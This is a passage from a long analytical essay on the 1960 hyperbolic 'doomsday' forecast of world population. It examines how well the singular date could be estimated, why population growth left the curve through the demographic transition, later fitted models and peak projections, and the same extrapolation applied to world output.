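Setting φ = 1 gives the simple model. With a lower φ, each further percentage gain in technology takes more people. If φ = 0 and 1−α is one-third, doubling the population raises its growth rate by 59 percent instead of 100 percent. Population still reaches infinity, but along a different curve. The singularity disappears only if φ is −2 or lower. At φ = −2, each time technology doubles, the next 1 percent gain takes eight times as many people.

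Moore's Law is far from that threshold. At one doubling every two years, chip density rises about a millionfold in forty years. If the number of researchers needed rises 18-fold over the same period, it grows by only about 16 percent with each doubling of density. But chips are only one industry, and an unusually successful one. Garfinkel found that estimating one of the model's key parameters from more recent data may be enough to eliminate hyperbolic growth.

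Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that a shortage of ideas is slowing growth. In 45 years of data on US firms, patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' average growth for a given growth in patents fell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, but if the finding is right, something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing firms down. The feedback depends on output, so slower growth weakens it whether or not ideas are scarce.

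The increasing difficulty of finding new ideas matters much more once extra output stops producing extra people. If φ is below 1 and the population is constant, technology improves by a smaller percentage each year, so growth slows instead of continuing exponentially.

### What a mechanism adds to a forecast

Kremer's derivation assumes that higher output leads to a larger population. Unlike a fitted curve alone, it therefore identifies a specific link that can fail and provides a way to check it, since income per person should hardly rise as long as population growth absorbs every gain in output.

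By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 percent a year during the nineteenth century, so population growth was already failing to absorb all the gains well before the 1960 forecast. No one could have dated the slowdown from these figures, because population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s. Kremer published the model in 1993, when the slowdown was already visible, so the model did not predict it. But a forecaster in 1960 who had thought of the mechanism could have found reason for doubt in the income figures, though not in the population totals.

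## How well past data fix the singular date

Even if the feedback between people and technology had continued and the equation N = K/(t_s − t)^k had been exactly right, a forecaster would still have had to estimate its three constants from a few uncertain population figures. The singular date, t_s, is hard to estimate precisely because a date that is far off can still fit the figures if K and k are adjusted to compensate.

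### Date against exponent

A later singular date makes the curve rise less steeply over the years covered by the data, but a larger k makes it steeper, so increasing both together barely changes the fit.

Yakovenko reports that the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *The End of the Growth Era?*, tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. One version of their paper lists the same exponents for a world stock index, with each date ten years later, but a simple check shows that the values suit population too. By their figures, the world had 1 billion people in 1804 and 6 billion in 1999. A curve through both points satisfies

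((t_s − 1804)/(t_s − 1999))^k = 6

which gives k = 0.90, 1.02 and 1.14 for the three dates. The table shows what these curves give for other years, in billions of people unless marked:

| Singular date | k | AD 1 | 1927 | 1960 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.90 | 138 million | 2.03 | 2.88 | 38 |
| 2040 | 1.02 | 110 million | 2.13 | 3.03 | 18 |
| 2050 | 1.14 | 90 million | 2.20 | 3.14 | 14 |
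| Historical estimate | – | 170–300 million | 2.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 |

All three curves come within about 10 percent of the population estimates for 1927 and 1960. The 1960 paper's fit missed its data by about 7 percent on average, so data of that quality give little reason to prefer one date over another. But for 2026, the highest curve gives more than two and a half times as many people as the lowest.

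Von Foerster and colleagues gave k a margin of ±0.009, which looks too narrow. Moving the singular date by 5.5 years, their margin for the date, changes k by about 0.02, even for a curve that runs from the year 1 to 1958. They may have calculated the margin for each constant while holding the others fixed, in which case their margin for the date is also too narrow.

### Two ways to plot the same data

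The 1960 graph measures time in years left before the singular date, so that date had to be chosen before any point could be plotted. A later date moves the recent points a long way on the graph's logarithmic scale and the old ones hardly at all. For example, making the date ten years later changes the time left from 31 years to 41 for the population of 1999, and from 2,029 to 2,039 for that of the year 1. The points still lie close to a straight line, but the line's steepness, k, increases.

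If the data were perfect, only the right date would make the line straight, but with errors of several percent it looks straight for a wide range of dates. Yakovenko considers this kind of graph suitable for finding the exponent but not the date.

An inverse plot has ordinary calendar years along the bottom, so nobody has to choose a singular date in advance. If k is 1, the line through any two points reaches zero at the singular date. When population grows from a to b in D years, that date is D × a/(b − a) years after the second point. With Johansen and Sornette's dates for each billion, growth from 1 to 2 billion (1804 to 1927) gives a singular date of 2050, and growth from 2 to 3 billion (1927 to 1960) gives 2026. The next three billions, reached in 1974, 1987 and 1999, give 2016, 2039 and 2059.

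A true hyperbola would give the same singular date whichever data points were used. The agreement between the 1927–1960 figure and the famous forecast is partly luck, since dating the third billion one year later would move the singular date by three years. The inverse plot also assumes that k is exactly 1. For any other exponent, 1/N^(1/k) falls in a straight line instead, so a forecaster who doesn't know k faces the original trade-off again.

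### Johansen and Sornette's estimate of 2052

Johansen and Sornette also estimated the singular date from the data. They used United Nations world population figures for 18 dates from the year 0 to 1998, and in one version added the estimate that the population reached 6 billion in October 1999. The simple power law then fitted best with a singular date of 2078 and an exponent of 1.9, almost twice the 1960 value.

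They next added a wave to the curve, a term containing cos(ω ln(t_s − t) + φ), where ω and φ are constants. The wave oscillates faster and faster as the singular date t_s approaches. With their ω of 6.3, the time left until that date shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one crest to the next. They had found similar patterns in stock prices before crashes and expected them near singularities in general.

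Adding the wave cut the typical error from 111 million people to 30 million and moved the singular date earlier, to 2056. But the new formula has seven adjustable constants for 18 or 19 data points, so a better fit was to be expected. Johansen and Sornette reply that three of the constants can be calculated from the others and should not count as free. However, the computer still sets them to fit the data. The formula also had a second solution, with its singularity in 2079.

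To test how stable the date was, they repeated the fit on shortened versions of the series. Leaving out the oldest one, two or three figures changed little, with dates between 2053 and 2059. Leaving out recent figures mattered much more:

| Last figure used | Fitted singular date | Exponent | Years from last figure to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 1.20 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 1.25 | 63 |
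| 1990 | 2043 | 1.24 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 1.39 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 1.46 | 62 |

Thirty years of additional data moved the predicted singularity 28 years later. If the equation had been right, new data should have narrowed the range around one date. But growth had stopped accelerating. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (Hüsler and Sornette, 2011) found that the superexponential growth of population had lasted only until 1960.

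Johansen and Sornette excluded the result for the series ending in 1970 as a significant discrepancy, and the other seven series gave a singular date of 2052 ± 10. This margin is the spread between fits that share most of their data, so it is not a margin of error in the usual sense. The excluded series was also the only one that ended before the slowdown.

They offered economic data as independent support. For the Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790, they found many solutions and kept five, with singular dates from 2007 to 2067. The best solution put the singularity in 2053, with an error of 0.23582, and the next best put it in 2046, with an error of 0.23584. They called the agreement between population and the economic series "quite remarkable" and gave a joint date of 2052 ± 10, which they read as the end of an era and not as a literal infinity. The agreement is less impressive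 because they had many solutions to choose from and kept only those whose constants resembled the ones from earlier market crashes.

### How an error in the date grows

On the simple hyperbola, an error of d years in the singular date changes the calculated population by a fraction of roughly d divided by the years left until that date. The 1960 margin of 5.5 years therefore meant an error of about 8 percent in the population calculated for the start of 1960, with 67 years left, and about 55 percent ten years before the singular date.

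The rule works only while d is small compared with the time left. If the singularity comes 5.5 years early, the population ten years before the expected date is 10/4.5, or 2.2, times the calculated figure; if it comes 5.5 years late, the population is about 35 percent lower. A forecaster can adjust C so that both curves match the known population of 1960, but the population ten years before the expected date could still be twice the calculated figure or 30 percent below it. By May 2021, five and a half years before the expected date, the range of possible populations had no upper limit.

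### Could Charlemagne have found the date?

According to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the singular date to within 300 years if he had known the equation and had the population evidence of his time. On the same assumptions, the margin of error would have been 110 years for Elizabeth I, 30 for Napoleon and about 10 for someone making the prediction in 1960.

These figures are margins around 2026, but *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) mistakes the first and third for forecasts, as if Charlemagne would have expected the singularity 300 years after his own time. The margins shrink mainly because each later ruler lived closer to 2026. The 300 years for 800 are about 24 percent of the time then left until 2026, the 110 years for 1600 are about 26 percent, the 30 years for 1810 are about 14 percent, and the 10 years claimed for 1960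 are 15 percent.

The 1960 paper doesn't show the calculation. If the rulers knew the constants as well as the form of the equation, the test only measures how accurately people at the time could have estimated the world's population. If they knew only the form, they would have had to estimate the constants from very few figures, and the claimed accuracy is hard to believe.

In either case, someone had to give them the equation. Von Foerster and colleagues chose it in 1960 because of their theory and kept it because it matched the data up to 1958. Charlemagne had no reason to prefer a hyperbola to an exponential curve, or to no growth at all. The test also counted a prediction as accurate if it agreed with 2026, which was itself an extrapolation rather than the date of an observed event. At most, the test shows that the old population figures are consistent with the later curve.

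A fairer test would let the forecaster choose the equation from early data alone. Yakovenko fitted modern estimates for the years from 10,000 BC to 1700 with an equation that begins as an exponential and turns into a hyperbola, and got a singularity in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with excellent historical knowledge and this equation would have missed the date predicted in 1960 by about 1,100 years.

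### The quality of ancient population figures

If old population figures are partly guesses, even their agreement with a later curve is weak evidence. The 1960 paper's sources ranged from *Harper's Book of Facts* of 1906 to the United Nations. Many later studies rely on an atlas of population history that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that ancient China and Rome took censuses, and quotes McEvedy and Jones's defence of their figures as more than "simple speculation".

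Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, is much more critical, considering the figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas "little more than guesses" for most countries before 1500. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from their view of its economy, so their figures are a poor test of any theory linking population to the economy.

The smoothness of the estimates is a further problem. Johansen and Sornette mention that statisticians produced all the world totals for past centuries with some kind of regression model, which draws a regular curve through scattered evidence. A smooth formula will naturally fit points that came from another smooth formula. The real population may have jumped and fallen in ways that the estimates don't show.

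Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, calls the data since the time of Christ "exceptionally good". Separate estimates for the years between 400 and 1850 lie within 10 percent of their average, although those for AD 1 differ from theirs by up to 30 percent. But estimates can agree because their compilers relied on the same evidence, and Nielsen acknowledges that the two main collections in the study draw on almost the same primary sources.

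The oldest population figures could in principle settle the trade-off between date and exponent. The three curves in the table above give populations of 90 to 138 million for AD 1. Published estimates for that year span a wider range, and all three curves fall below the lowest estimate.

### One hyperbola or several?

Researchers do not agree on how much of history a single hyperbola covers. Carter (2010), in *Hominid evolution*, applies the equation to all the time since *Homo sapiens* emerged, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is too loose to give a useful date. For example, with 3 billion people alive, a constant C of 150 billion person-years leaves 50 years until the singularity, while a C of 250 billion leaves 83. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the 1960 curve best describes the first 290 years of the Industrial Revolution,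 and Yakovenko finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700.

Nielsen divides the past 12,000 years into three hyperbolas, each a separate straight line on an inverse plot. Population left the first line between 500 BC and AD 500 and moved to a much slower one. It changed lines again between 1200 and 1400, a period that included the Mongol conquests, severe famines and the Black Death, and began to leave the third around 1950. Nielsen gives the height and slope of each line, from which we can calculate where it reaches zero. The table compares these dates with those from other fits:

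| Fit | Years of data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, first line | 10,000–500 BC | AD 103 |
| Nielsen, second line | AD 500–1200 | 2013 |
| Nielsen, third line | 1400–1950 | 2037 |
| Nielsen, one line for the whole period | AD 500–2015 | 2078 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | AD 1 to the 1950s | 2027 |
| Johansen and Sornette, without the wave | AD 0–1999 | 2078 |
| Yakovenko, early period | 10,000 BC–AD 1700 | 3130 |
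| Yakovenko, late period | 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 1000–2020 | 2084 |

If Nielsen's first line is real, a forecaster in 500 BC could have fitted 9,500 years of growth and predicted infinite population for AD 103. Growth slowed instead. However, the figures for those years are very rough, and dividing a series into pieces always improves the fit, because each piece adds constants and the researcher chooses where to cut. The economist Robin Hanson also divides the history of world output into pieces, but he uses a sequence of exponentials, which have no singular date.

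Bellina and colleagues give a margin of 0.6 years for their date of 2084, though the 3 percent error they report for the slope of the line implies about two years. Both margins are tiny compared with the 54 years between their date and Yakovenko's. That gap comes from the choice of years and the fitting method, which neither margin accounts for. Bellina and colleagues forced their curve through the actual population of 2020, which was already far below the 1960 curve.

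The hyperbola may also only approximate another equation. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives it from an equation in which growth per head rises exponentially with population. The two agree while the feedback is weak, so it would be hard to tell them apart using data from the early part of the curve. The approximation fails near the singularity. With the same constants, the full equation would reach infinity sooner, because its growth rate is always higher.

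### Growth in steps

Bellina and colleagues also question whether the equation should contain a singularity at all. Instead of continuous growth, their alternative calculates growth in steps, using the population at the start of each step:

new N = N + hN²/C

where h is the length of the step in years. Like the delay between birth and parenthood that Keay raised, the steps keep the population finite at every date.

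Take C = 180 billion person-years and start with 1.8 billion people in 1927, as in the first section's example. With steps of 25 years, the first increase is 25 × 1.8²/180 = 0.45 billion, which gives 2.25 billion in 1952. The next is 25 × 2.25²/180 = 0.70 billion, which gives 2.95 billion in 1977. Continuing in the same way, and repeating the calculation with steps of one year, gives these populations in billions:

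| Year | Continuous growth | One-year steps | 25-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| 1977 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 2.95 |
| 2002 | 7.2 | 6.84 | 4.16 |
| 2027 | infinite | 55 | 6.6 |
| 2052 | no valid value | a number with about 700,000 digits | 12.6 |

The one-year version stays close to the continuous one for decades, but it remains finite through 2027 and reaches 86 trillion people in 2034. The 25-year version happens to come near the real population in 2027, but it is much too low for 1977, when the world had more than 4 billion people.

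Bellina and colleagues make the same point with a list of 27 milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Their continuous equation for the rate of milestones becomes infinite in about 2058. In the stepwise version, the wait for the next milestone is one divided by the current rate, which puts the next two in about 2045 and 2065. The 2065 date, which they call "purely speculative", falls after the supposed singularity.

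Calculating growth in discrete time steps removes the infinity but does not make the forecast more reliable, because the result depends on the length of the step. For 2027, monthly steps give about 400 billion people and daily steps about 8 trillion. Daily, monthly and yearly steps fit the data up to 1977 almost equally well, because annual growth was still small.

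## Why population growth left the curve

The size of a time step matters only near the singular date, but population left the 1960 curve more than thirty years before that date. The table compares the 1960 formula with United Nations mid-year estimates, in billions of people. The 2026 figure is the one DeGeurin reports.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
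| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.05 | 7% above |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.15 | 12% below |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 38% below |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 98% below |

The formula was 7 percent too low at the start, close to its average error on the older data. The real population stayed above the formula's value until around 1993. After that, the formula overestimated the population by a rapidly growing amount, which reached about 4 billion people by 2010.

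### Ahead of schedule but slowing down

Those who later checked the forecast compared population totals, which seemed to support it. The systems scientist Umpleby lists two such checks, both published in *Science*: the mathematician James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (July 1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (September 1987). Both found the population on or ahead of the curve. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) also says the equation was on track through 1973. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts the population ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the article and its singular date. Current UN estimates put it about 1 percent behind by then, a gap too small to show whether it was ahead or behind.

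These verdicts were right about the number of people. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, at slightly over 2 percent a year, and in the 1960 equation the growth rate has to rise whenever the population does. Johansen and Sornette's dates for the third to sixth billion give average growth rates that we can compare with the formula's:

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth by the 1960 formula |
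|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1974–1987 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1987–1999 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The two kinds of verdict are linked by a simple rule. Let R be the actual population divided by the formula's. Then

(dR/dt)/R = actual growth rate − formula's growth rate

The population's lead over the formula grows while its growth rate is higher than the formula's. Once the rate is lower, the lead shrinks, but it may take years to disappear. The lead was therefore largest when the two rates were equal, around 1974. Serrin's letter appeared a year later, so the forecast looked most conservative just as growth was falling behind it. A 12 percent lead would last 24 years if growth fell short by a constant half a percentage point a year. The shortfall kept widening, so the lead lasted about 19 years.

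In 1975 it would have been hard to tell from the growth rate whether the slowdown would last. The rate had been falling for only about a decade, and it had dipped before. In Kremer's figures it was negative for the whole fourteenth century and then recovered. The later decline also paused. Kremer puts growth at 1.8 percent in the 1980s, and Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* (2024) dates the next steep fall, from 1.8 to 1.25 percent, to about 1988 to 2005. Someone writing in 1987 could reasonably have thought that growth had steadied.

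But even a steady growth rate conflicted with the equation. The population had risen by two-thirds since 1960, so under the equation the growth rate should have risen by about two-thirds as well. A plot of the inverse of population against time would also have shown the problem. In 1987 the population was 7 percent above the curve with a singularity in 2026, but on the inverse plot, a straight line through the points for the two latest billions reached zero in 2039.

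### More surviving children

Demographers call the process behind the slowdown the demographic transition. Death rates fall first and birth rates follow, often decades later, so population growth speeds up and then slows down. For example, a country with 40 births and 35 deaths a year per thousand people grows by 0.5 percent a year. If deaths fall to 15 and births stay the same, it grows by 2.5 percent. If births then fall to 17 and deaths to 8, growth drops to 0.9 percent, although people are much healthier than before.

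Von Foerster and colleagues wrote when, as Gibbs notes, better medicine, sanitation and food production had rapidly cut death rates in many parts of the world but birth rates were still high. In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, explains the forecast's failure in these terms. Ediev attributes the strong growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, above all among children. Once few children die, reducing child mortality further adds little to growth.

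A simplified calculation shows how quickly the effect runs out. Assume that every woman who reaches adulthood has six children, three of them girls, and that a generation lasts 30 years. The population's growth then depends on how many of the girls live to become mothers:

| Girls who become mothers | Mothers in the next generation, per mother | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.0 | 0% |
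| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 1.4% |
| 3 in 4 | 2.25 | 2.7% |
| 95 in 100 | 2.85 | 3.5% |
| All | 3.0 | 3.7% |

If every family has six children, raising the share of girls who survive from one in three to three in four takes a stationary population to growth of 2.7 percent a year. Raising it from 95 percent to 100 percent adds less than 0.2 percentage points, which brings growth to its maximum of 3.7 percent. On a hyperbola, the growth rate must keep rising without limit. The 1960 curve reaches 3.7 percent at about the start of 2000, so even a population in which every child survived would have begun to fall behind it then.

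### The limit on births

Larger families could have kept growth rising a little longer. But Ediev also argues that biology limits how many children a woman can have, so nobody could have expected the hyperbola to work as a long-term forecast. If women had ten children each and all of them survived, the calculation above would give growth of 5.4 percent a year, a rate the curve passes in 2008.

Like the earlier objection about the length of a pregnancy, this limit does not explain when population growth left the curve. Growth fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, when that rate was only about 1.9 percent a year and many countries were growing faster. Growth stopped accelerating because parents had fewer children than they could have had.

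### Why parents chose smaller families

Ediev says that people had already installed the "peoplo-stat" that the 1960 article called for. The number of children they want has fallen, and in surveys from almost every part of the world, people say they want about two. Replacement fertility, the level that keeps a population constant, is slightly higher, at about 2.1 births per woman in countries with low mortality and somewhat more where more girls die young.

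Several changes lead parents to have fewer children. Couples who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive and delays the age at which children can earn. Women with good jobs give up more income when they leave work to raise a child, and contraception makes it easier to limit births. Turner (2025), in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, finds lower fertility in every society that is prosperous and has well-educated women, and considers the pattern consistent over half a century.

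In Kremer's simple model, extra output always produces extra people. For most of history, this link held mainly because families with more food lost fewer children. But parents in richer countries increasingly spent the gains on a higher standard of living and on more schooling for fewer children. Invention continued and incomes kept rising, but neither made the next generation much larger, so the feedback that was supposed to drive population toward infinity stopped working.

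Wealth is only part of the explanation, because fertility is now falling in poor countries too. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. Using data since 1950, they found a downward trend in 219 countries and territories, with no clear long-term stabilisation in any. Poorer and less educated groups used to have many more children than richer ones, which held up the world average, but that difference is shrinking. The economists even think it possible that very rich countries will end up with the highest fertility, though still below replacement. If so, income alone can't explain the fall, and a model that reduces births whenever income rises may fail too.

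They estimate world fertility in 2026 at about 2.2 births per woman or fewer, roughly the replacement level. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes the judgement that this "has never happened before, not in wars or pandemics". Two-thirds of people already live in countries with fertility below 2.1, according to Nater (2026) in *Experts*.

Population can still grow for decades after fertility reaches replacement. Today's young adults come from the larger families of the 1990s and 2000s, and there are so many of them that even two children per couple means a large number of births. The people now dying belong to smaller generations. This effect, which demographers call population momentum, is another reason totals respond so late. A fall in births slows growth at once, but the total shrinks only when deaths outnumber births.

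### A passing pattern treated as a law

In the anniversary essay in *Science*, Birchenall made a broader criticism. According to News.at, Birchenall accepts the mathematics and credits von Foerster with recognising that population growth was accelerating, but says the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as a timeless universal law. Birchenall argues that social patterns, unlike physical laws, depend on changing circumstances.

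Birchenall and Ediev both find that the curve agrees extremely well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. A forecaster in 1960 could hardly have dismissed such a long record as a coincidence. The demographic transition is also partly tied to the feedback between people and technology. Inventions in farming, sanitation and medicine helped to keep children alive, which was one way that more output led to more people. The feedback may therefore have been real while it lasted, but the 1960 equation had no term for the two limits on it, the survival of nearly all children and the number of births that parents want.

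Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that Birchenall overlooks the humour of the original article. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, says von Foerster meant to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for a society that adapts. If so, Birchenall and von Foerster agree. But Birchenall's charge does fit the article's argument that technology would remain adequate because it always had.

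Birchenall applies the same warning to today's low birth rates. To show how absurd it would be to project them forward unchanged, he extended Japan's current rate of natural decrease, the excess of deaths over births, much further than the 66 years of the 1960 forecast. A rough version of his exercise can use figures from *Japan now sells more adult nappies than baby nappies* (Kiran Journals, 2026), which reports that more than two people die in Japan for every baby born and that the country loses nearly a million people a year. With a population of about 120 million, that is a decline of roughly 0.75 percent a year. At that constant rate, the population would halve every 92 years, and only one person would be left after about 2,500 years. If the country instead lost a constant million people a year, nobody would be left after 120 years.

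Both calculations start from the same facts, and a few years of data would not be enough to distinguish them. Neither is a sensible forecast, because the number of children people have can change again. South Korea's fertility fell from 1.48 births per woman in 2000 to well below one, but 송 (2026), in *[과학 핫이슈] 오늘이 '인류 종말의 날'?*, reports that it has now risen for three years in a row, to 0.87 in August 2026. The rise shows that the trend of the previous two decades was not a law either, though fertility is still less than half the replacement level and the decline may not be over.

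### Yakovenko's bend in the curve

Yakovenko tried to find a formula that includes the slowdown, using estimates of world population from 10,000 BC to 2023 and dividing the record into stages. Until about 3000 BC, population grew almost exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Had that continued, there would be about 200 million people today. Growth then accelerated slowly, along a path that would have produced about 800 million people by now and reached infinity in 3130.

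Around 1693, when the world had about 580 million people, growth changed to a much steeper hyperbola with a singular date of 2030. The constant C fell from 1,090 billion person-years to 263 billion, so a population of a given size grew about four times as fast as before. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He supports this by showing that between 1700 and 2000 the carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in proportion to population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people.

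That proportion is weak evidence about the cause, since any two quantities that follow similar curves will be nearly proportional. Coal was also a minor source of energy for most of the world in the eighteenth century, when the faster growth had already begun. New crops from the Americas are at least as plausible an explanation for the early part of that growth.

After 2000 the points on the inverse plot lie clearly above the straight line. Yakovenko describes the bend with a formula that physicists use for two lines that approach each other but never cross:

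1/N = √((t_s − t)² + τ²)/C

Here τ is a constant of 32 years. Long before the singular date, t_s − t is much larger than τ, so the formula is almost the same as the simple hyperbola. At the singular date, t_s − t is zero, so the population peaks at C/τ, or about 8.2 billion, and then falls. With a small correction for the slower growth of earlier centuries, Yakovenko gets a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030.

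The table gives the results of the fit in billions, with and without the bend:

| Year | Hyperbola alone | With the bend | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.02 |
| 1975 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.07 |
| 1987 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.05 |
| 2000 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 6.15 |
| 2010 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2026 | 75 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

The formula with the bend comes within 10 percent of every figure, while the hyperbola without it is 18 percent too high in 1960 and 41 percent too high in 2000. Yakovenko's description of the years from 1700 to 2000 as hyperbolic is therefore less accurate for the last few decades. The error looks small on the inverse plot because the gap of 2.5 billion people in 2000 takes up only about 3 percent of the distance between the line's height in 1700 and zero.

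The growth rates fit less well than the totals. In Yakovenko's formula, growth peaks at about 1.6 percent a year in the late 1990s, but real growth exceeded 2 percent three decades earlier. For 2026 the formula gives growth of about 0.4 percent, roughly half the recent average of 0.85 percent given in Do the Math. The total is close to the curve, but with growth this much faster, population is likely to overshoot the formula's peak. The 2026 figure of 8.3 billion is already slightly above that peak, partly because the World Bank figures that Yakovenko used run a little below the UN's.

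Yakovenko argues that population growth can't keep accelerating along a hyperbola, because a population can't change much faster than its members live and die. On a hyperbola, the time in which population would grow by a factor of about 2.7 at its current rate equals the time left until the singularity. This growth time is 300 years when the singularity is 300 years away, and it eventually becomes shorter than a human life, the point beyond which Yakovenko says growth can't go on accelerating. The shortest growth time in the formula is 64 years, which is close to a lifetime. But the world's population grew faster than that in the 1960s, and some countries grew much faster, so the length of a human life doesn't explain why growth stopped accelerating when it did, though it may explain why growth stops accelerating eventually.

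The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed another formula, in which the number of people added each year peaks at the singular date and then declines, so that population levels off instead of shrinking. Yakovenko rejects it because the yearly increase had already begun to fall, whereas the inverse plot puts the singular date at 2030. The same objection applies to Yakovenko's formula, in which the yearly increase peaks in about 2007, at 103 million people, while in the UN's figures it peaked around 1990. Both formulas look like a hyperbola in the distant past, and neither includes births or deaths, so centuries of data cannot settle whether population will level off or fall.

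### When will population peak?

The UN also expects a peak, but much later. It projects births and deaths country by country, and its 2024 revision has world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still reported 10.3 billion in the 2080s as the UN's projection in July 2026. The 2022 revision had a peak of 10.43 billion in 2086. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's projection lies between the UN's and Yakovenko's:

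| Projection | Peak population (billions) | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 8.23 | 2030 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9.0 | 2056 |
| UN, 2024 revision | 10.3 | mid-2080s |
| UN, 2022 revision | 10.43 | 2086 |

The US Census Bureau's projection is closer to the UN's. Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects about 10.23 billion people in 2060. By its figures, people aged 65 and over now outnumber children under five for the first time.

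Yakovenko and the UN largely agree about past population, since most of their figures come from the same national censuses and registers. Their projected peaks differ by 2 billion people and more than fifty years because they make different assumptions about the future. The UN assumes that fertility will fall slowly in countries where it is still high, and stay near its present level or recover slightly in many where it is low. Yakovenko makes no assumption about fertility, but the formula is symmetrical around 2030, so population has to fall as fast as it rose. It gives 5.82 billion people in 2062, the same as in 1998. The world's population would have to shrink by an average of 1.1 percent a year for 32 years, faster than Japan's is shrinking now. In the long run, Yakovenko's equations lead to a stable population of 443 million.

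A peak in 2030 is hard to reconcile with current growth. At 0.85 percent a year, the world would have about 8.6 billion people by then, and only a sudden surge in deaths or collapse in births could bring growth to zero in four years. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later, which would still be earlier than the UN projects. He also points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak to earlier dates.

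A peak around the middle of the century is much more plausible. If growth fell from 1.8 percent in 1988 to 0.85 percent in about 2024 and continued to fall by the same amount each year, it would reach zero around 2056. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick project the same date, but the agreement is partly luck, because the decline has been uneven and a straight line through it is one more extrapolation. Their projection and the UN's may differ by only a few percent in the 2030s, so it will again take a long time to tell from the total population which is right. It should be possible to tell sooner from the number of births each year.

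## The same extrapolation applied to world output

Population growth slowed after the 1960s, but the world economy kept growing quickly. Between 2000 and 2019, population rose by a quarter, while gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year, doubled. Some researchers therefore looked for accelerating growth in output instead.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) suggests that output now reflects people's abilities better than population does. Output may also better measure the capacity to innovate, since it pays for laboratories, schools and machines as well as for raising children. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses gross world product for this reason.

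Roodman, who then worked for Open Philanthropy, illustrates the feedback with an imaginary economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Each input then gains 4 units, tripling from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. In the next round, output rises 49-fold.

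Standard growth theory avoids this result. In the model that Robert Solow published in the 1950s, technology and labour grow at fixed rates that output can't affect, so the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research, so technology should depend on output. But output per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 percent a year, and Roodman admits that his approach doesn't readily explain why. Given this record and slowing population growth, a conventional forecaster would expect world output to grow by 2.5 percent a year or less later this century.

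### Estimating ancient output

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) sets out the full model, though Roodman posted it on a preprint server only in 2026. The data cover 36 dates from 10,000 BC to 2019. Nobody recorded world output in ancient times, so Roodman multiplies estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For 10,000 BC, he multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year in 1990 dollars, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. This gives a world output of $1.6 billion, compared with $73.6 trillion in 2019.

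Maddison estimated average income for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, output in the series grows 171-fold, with population growing 110-fold and average income only 1.6-fold. The ancient output figures are therefore mostly McEvedy and Jones's population estimates converted to another unit, and they have the same weaknesses. The assumption is probably also wrong for the Black Death, since average income in the series falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that it rose in Europe after the plague.

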